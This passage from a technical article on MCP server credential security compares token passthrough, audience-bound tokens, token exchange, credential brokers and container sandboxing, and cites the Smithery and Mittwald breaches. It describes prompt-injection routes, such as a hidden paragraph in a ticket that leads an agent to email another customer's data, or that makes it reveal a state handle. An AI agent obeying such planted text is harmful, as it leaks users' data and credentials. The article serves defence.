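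More recent studies measured other things. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30% of live remote servers in 2026, but they looked at how clients log in to a server, not how the server logs in to other services. Kraishan's corrected rate of 0.26% for insecure handling of secrets comes from three patterns that flag mistakes in a server's code, so a server can pass that check and still keep a permanent key in its environment.

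Astrix released a program called MCP Secret Wrapper, which fetches a key from a vault (a service for storing secrets) and puts it into the server's environment at launch. This removes the key from the settings file, but the handler and its dependencies still receive it. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't reduce what a key can access or how long it lasts. The wrapper also needs a way to log in to the vault, which a thief on the same machine might be able to use.

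### Token passthrough

In token passthrough, each client sends a remote server a token for the outside service, and the server forwards it unchanged, so the server's developer can avoid storing keys. For example, if the helpdesk runs as a remote service, the support worker's agent could send it a token that the email service issued, and the helpdesk would attach that token to every email it sends.

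The Model Context Protocol security guide gives several reasons against this:

- **Limits stop working.** The helpdesk may restrict recipients or cap the number of emails. But the token works directly at the email service, so anyone who holds it can go around the helpdesk and its limits. The helpdesk can't narrow the token's scopes either.
- **Records become misleading.** The email service's log shows the support worker as the sender, although the helpdesk made the request. The helpdesk may not be able to read the token, in which case it can't tell its own callers apart.
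- **One theft spreads.** If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use the token at the others.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token from that service's own authorization server, rather than reuse the token it received from the client.

Kraishan's scanner flagged token passthrough in 0.68% of servers, or 0.54% after correcting for false alarms. The true rate is probably higher, because both real problems Kraishan found in unflagged files were forwarded credentials. The census also includes many local servers that never receive a token from a client, so the rate among servers that do receive one must be higher still.

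### Tokens that are worth less to a thief

The weakest remedy is to replace permanent keys with tokens that expire soon and allow few actions. The shop could give the helpdesk an email token that only sends messages and lasts 15 minutes, and a database login that only reads tickets. Somebody who later finds the email token in an old log can't use it. But hostile code inside the server receives each new token, so a short lifetime does little against an attacker who keeps access to the server.

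Short access token lifetimes also make refresh tokens more valuable. A client usually holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The MCP specification only recommends short-lived access tokens, but it requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token at each use for clients that can't keep a built-in password secret. A stolen copy then stops working once the real client has used its own, and any attempt to reuse the old token is a sign of theft.

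A stronger remedy is to make each token valid for one named service, its audience. When the support worker's client requests a token, it names the helpdesk in a parameter called `resource`. The authorization server copies that name into the token, whose contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "support-worker-7",
  "aud": "https://helpdesk.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "tickets:read replies:send",
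  "exp": 1796472900
}
```

The authorization server signs these contents, so a thief can't change `aud` to another service. Someone who stole this token could call the helpdesk's tools as the support worker until it expired, but the parcel server and the email service would refuse it. The specification requires clients to send the parameter and servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. The binding also works only if the authorization server supports it.

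The helpdesk still needs some credential for the email service. Through token exchange, it can get one without holding a permanent key:

1. The helpdesk sends the worker's token to an authorization server that the email service trusts.
2. The authorization server checks that the worker may send email and that the helpdesk may act for this worker.
3. It issues a weaker token, valid only at the email service and only for sending.
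4. The helpdesk uses the new token, which can name both the worker and the helpdesk, so the email service's records are accurate.

A thief who copies the new token can use it to send email for that worker until the token expires, but not to read tickets. An attacker who controls the helpdesk can request more exchanges, but only those the authorization server's rules allow.

Token exchange works only if the services support it, and many don't yet. Oasis Security's *Stateless MCP is Simpler, Identity is More Complex Than Ever* reports that most companies' login systems don't support newer exchange methods such as ID-JAG. Oasis sells a product for this purpose, but its claim is plausible because many services still offer only a static key.

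### A broker that adds the key outside the sandbox

A credential broker works even with a static key, because the tool never receives it. The broker is a program outside the helpdesk's sandbox that handles each outgoing request:

1. The helpdesk's handler prepares a request to the email service, with a placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The request goes to the broker, since the sandbox has no other connection to the outside.
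3. The broker compares the destination and the type of request with its rules.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
5. It returns the reply, after removing the key if the email service has repeated it.

The broker has to read a request to change it, and an ordinary encrypted connection from the handler to the email service would prevent that. The handler can instead send the request to the broker over a private connection, and the broker encrypts it before sending it on to the service. For the customer database, the broker has to log in with the real password and then forward the helpdesk's queries. Docker uses a broker for the AI agents that review its catalogue and keeps their keys outside the container where the agents run.

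The remedies leave a thief with quite different things:

| What the helpdesk holds | Someone who copies it gets | Hostile code that keeps running gets |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent database password and email key | Both accounts, until somebody changes the secrets | The same |
| 15-minute email token and read-only database login | Sending for up to 15 minutes, and tickets if they can reach the database | The same access, with a new email token each time |
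| Worker's token for the helpdesk only | The helpdesk's four tools, until the token expires | The tokens of every worker who connects |
| Exchanged token for the email service | Sending email for one worker, until it expires | New tokens, within the authorization server's rules |
| Placeholder for a broker | Nothing usable outside the sandbox | Any request that the broker permits |

The broker's rules have to be narrow, because an attacker can misuse a key without seeing it. GitLab's *GHSA-8g7g-hmwm-6rv2* (2026) describes such a flaw in n8n-mcp, a server for the automation program n8n. Before version 2.50.1, a logged-in caller could supply a specially made workflow ID that sent the server's request, with its API key attached, to other addresses on the same n8n site. This bypassed the server's list of disabled tools. A broker that checked only the site's name would have added the key to those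 requests too. For the helpdesk's email key, the broker should allow only the API address for sending a message, so that the key can't be used to read old mail or change the account.

Whoever sets the destination also has to be trustworthy. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports a flaw in a Docker product that isolates agents from the developer's machine. After a user approved a harmless third-party kit, a later update could redirect the user's API keys to an attacker's server. Docker has fixed the flaw. A broker can avoid this problem by keeping its list of destinations where tool updates can't change it, and by asking the user again before adding to the list.

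### Confining the server's process

A broker protects only the secrets the shop has given it. The support worker's SSH keys and documents are still on the laptop, where hostile code can look for them immediately. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. Before the agent's first tool call, they started two programs on Windows, one that stole credentials and another that tampered with the clipboard. A gateway would have had no call to check, so the sandbox has to be in place before the server starts.

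If the shop runs the helpdesk in a Docker container, the host could launch it like this:

```
docker run -i --rm \
  --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --network helpdesk-net \
  -v /srv/helpdesk/reports:/srv/helpdesk/reports \
  example/helpdesk:1.4.2
```

**Files.** The container has its own file system, which `--read-only` protects against changes. The `-v` line shares only the folder that `export_report` needs with the laptop, so even the unrepaired version of that tool could overwrite only other reports. Sharing the worker's home directory would undo this protection. Sharing the socket that programs use to control Docker would be worse, because the server could use it to start a second container with access to the entire machine.

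**Network destinations.** The shop sets up `helpdesk-net` as an internal network containing only the helpdesk and the broker, so the helpdesk can contact only the broker. Bishop Fox likewise recommends a list of permitted destinations for each server. `fetch_page` won't work on this network if it has to reach arbitrary websites. The shop could run it as a separate server, in a second container with internet access but no secrets or customer records.

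**System calls.** Processes open files, start programs and make network connections through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. Docker blocks some dangerous, rarely needed system calls by default. Its `--cap-drop ALL` option removes a process's administrator powers, and `no-new-privileges` stops the process from regaining them. On Linux, a running process can also install a stricter filter for itself, such as one that stops it from starting any other program, so that an injected shell command would fail.

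Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape from a container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and offers stronger separation, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. That overhead is reasonable for a server from an unknown publisher. For most tools, though, mistakes in the settings are probably a more common danger than kernel flaws, because it is easy to share a folder the tool doesn't need.

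### Many secrets in one place

Even with a broker and a sandbox, the hidden paragraph in ticket 4182 could make the agent open another customer's ticket and email it to a stranger. The broker would add the email key because the request would look like any other reply. Preventing this requires the gateway's rule about recipients and the limit of one open ticket. Hostile code in the handler could also add a hidden recipient, as postmark-mcp did, unless the broker checked the recipients of each outgoing message.

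A broker also holds all the secrets that it keeps from the tools. The shop's broker has two, but a platform that hosts other people's servers may handle thousands. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found out how much one flaw in such a platform could expose. Smithery, a registry that also runs MCP servers for its users, built each server from a repository that the server's publisher had submitted. The flaw led from one build to nearly all of the hosted servers:

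1. A settings file in the repository named the folder to build from, and Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the repository. It was the same mistake as in the unrepaired `export_report`.
2. GitGuardian submitted a test server whose settings pointed outside the repository. The build copied in files from the build account's home directory.
3. Among them was a token that Smithery used to store server images at its hosting provider.
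4. The token could also control machines. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and could run commands on them as administrator.
5. On one server, GitGuardian recorded the incoming traffic and found a customer's API key in it.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June, and GitGuardian saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GitGuardian demonstrated the capture on only one server, so the estimate that thousands of customers' keys were at risk is inferred from what the token could access. The inference is reasonable because the same commands would have worked on the other servers.

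A token limited to storing images would have stopped the attack at the third step, even with the flaw in the build process. The customers' static keys increased the possible damage, because a captured key works until its owner replaces it. GitGuardian notes that OAuth can reduce such damage but does not prevent it. Also in 2025, attackers stole the OAuth secrets that the software company Salesloft stored for its customers.

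*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a later, similar attack on the German web host Mittwald, whose MCP server lets customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. The attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had connected to it, and then compromised 56 of their projects. The attacker didn't need the customers' passwords, because a session token represents a login that has already succeeded.

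### Does the July 2026 revision open a new route to stolen credentials?

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision does this. The argument concerns handles, which replaced sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers that need to remember something between calls now use handles. For example, a `create_draft` tool could return the handle `draft_7f3a`, which the model would pass back as an argument when it added text to the draft.

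Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, points out that the old session ID travelled in a header that the model never saw. A handle is part of the conversation, so an attacker could hide an instruction in a ticket that makes the agent reveal the handle. An attacker could also plant their own handle so that the agent writes the shop's data into the attacker's draft. Kale calls a handle obtained or planted in this way "a valid credential".

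Whether it is one depends on the server. The MCP security guide says that servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing each item under both its handle and its owner:

```python
# The user comes from the verified token, not from the call's arguments
draft = drafts.get((user_from_token, draft_id))
if draft is None:
    raise ValueError("No such draft")
```

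A stranger who presents the support worker's handle gets an error, and so does the support worker's agent if it presents a stranger's handle. The handle then needs no more secrecy than a ticket number. Kale also recommends checking handles on every request, so the disagreement is mainly about whether developers will do it.

The old design was not reliably safer. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, cites a flaw in the session code of MCP's official Python SDK. The code looked up a session by its ID alone and didn't check that the same user had created it, so any logged-in user with a leaked ID could take over the session. Alexander accepts that handles will leak more often, into chat logs and the instructions agents give each other.

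Few existing servers kept anything in a session that a thief could use. Alexander had a language model classify 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, and only 2.5% stored application data under the session ID, while another 0.5% tied login information to it. But new servers may use handles much more widely because the project now recommends them.

Kale's warning is right about servers without a login. Such a server can't check who is using a handle, so anyone who has the handle can use whatever it refers to. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. The randomness stops an attacker from guessing the handle, but if the agent reveals it, the attacker can use it until it expires.

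Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) found a more serious gap in Tasks, an extension for long-running jobs. A server gives the client a task ID, which the client later uses to collect the result. The proposal for the extension required servers to check on every request whether the client may access the task. The published text omitted this rule but kept the proposal's other three security rules. It also allowed servers to use task IDs as bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

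Mindgard considers the omission an editing mistake and has reported it to the maintainers. The core specification requires servers to ensure that no data goes to unauthorized parties, but Mindgard reads this requirement as covering only tokens issued for a different service. The wording seems broad enough to forbid giving one user's results to another. Still, a developer who follows the Tasks text step by step could easily leave out the check.

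The revision deprecates Roots, a feature through which a client sends a server a list of folders to work in. Pik also warns that the revision removes it, but according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Roots will be supported for at least twelve more months. Roots could never replace a sandbox, since a hostile process with the user's permissions could ignore the list.

Other changes in the revision make credentials harder to steal. A client must now keep each authorization server's credentials separate and never send them to another server. If an authorization server's response includes the server's identity, the client must check it before exchanging a login code for a token. These rules protect users only if the software applies them correctly. In September, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported that a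 malicious server could redirect the login exchange in the official Python kit and steal the client's credentials. Developers who use the kit need version 1.30.0 or 2.2.0, which fix the flaw.
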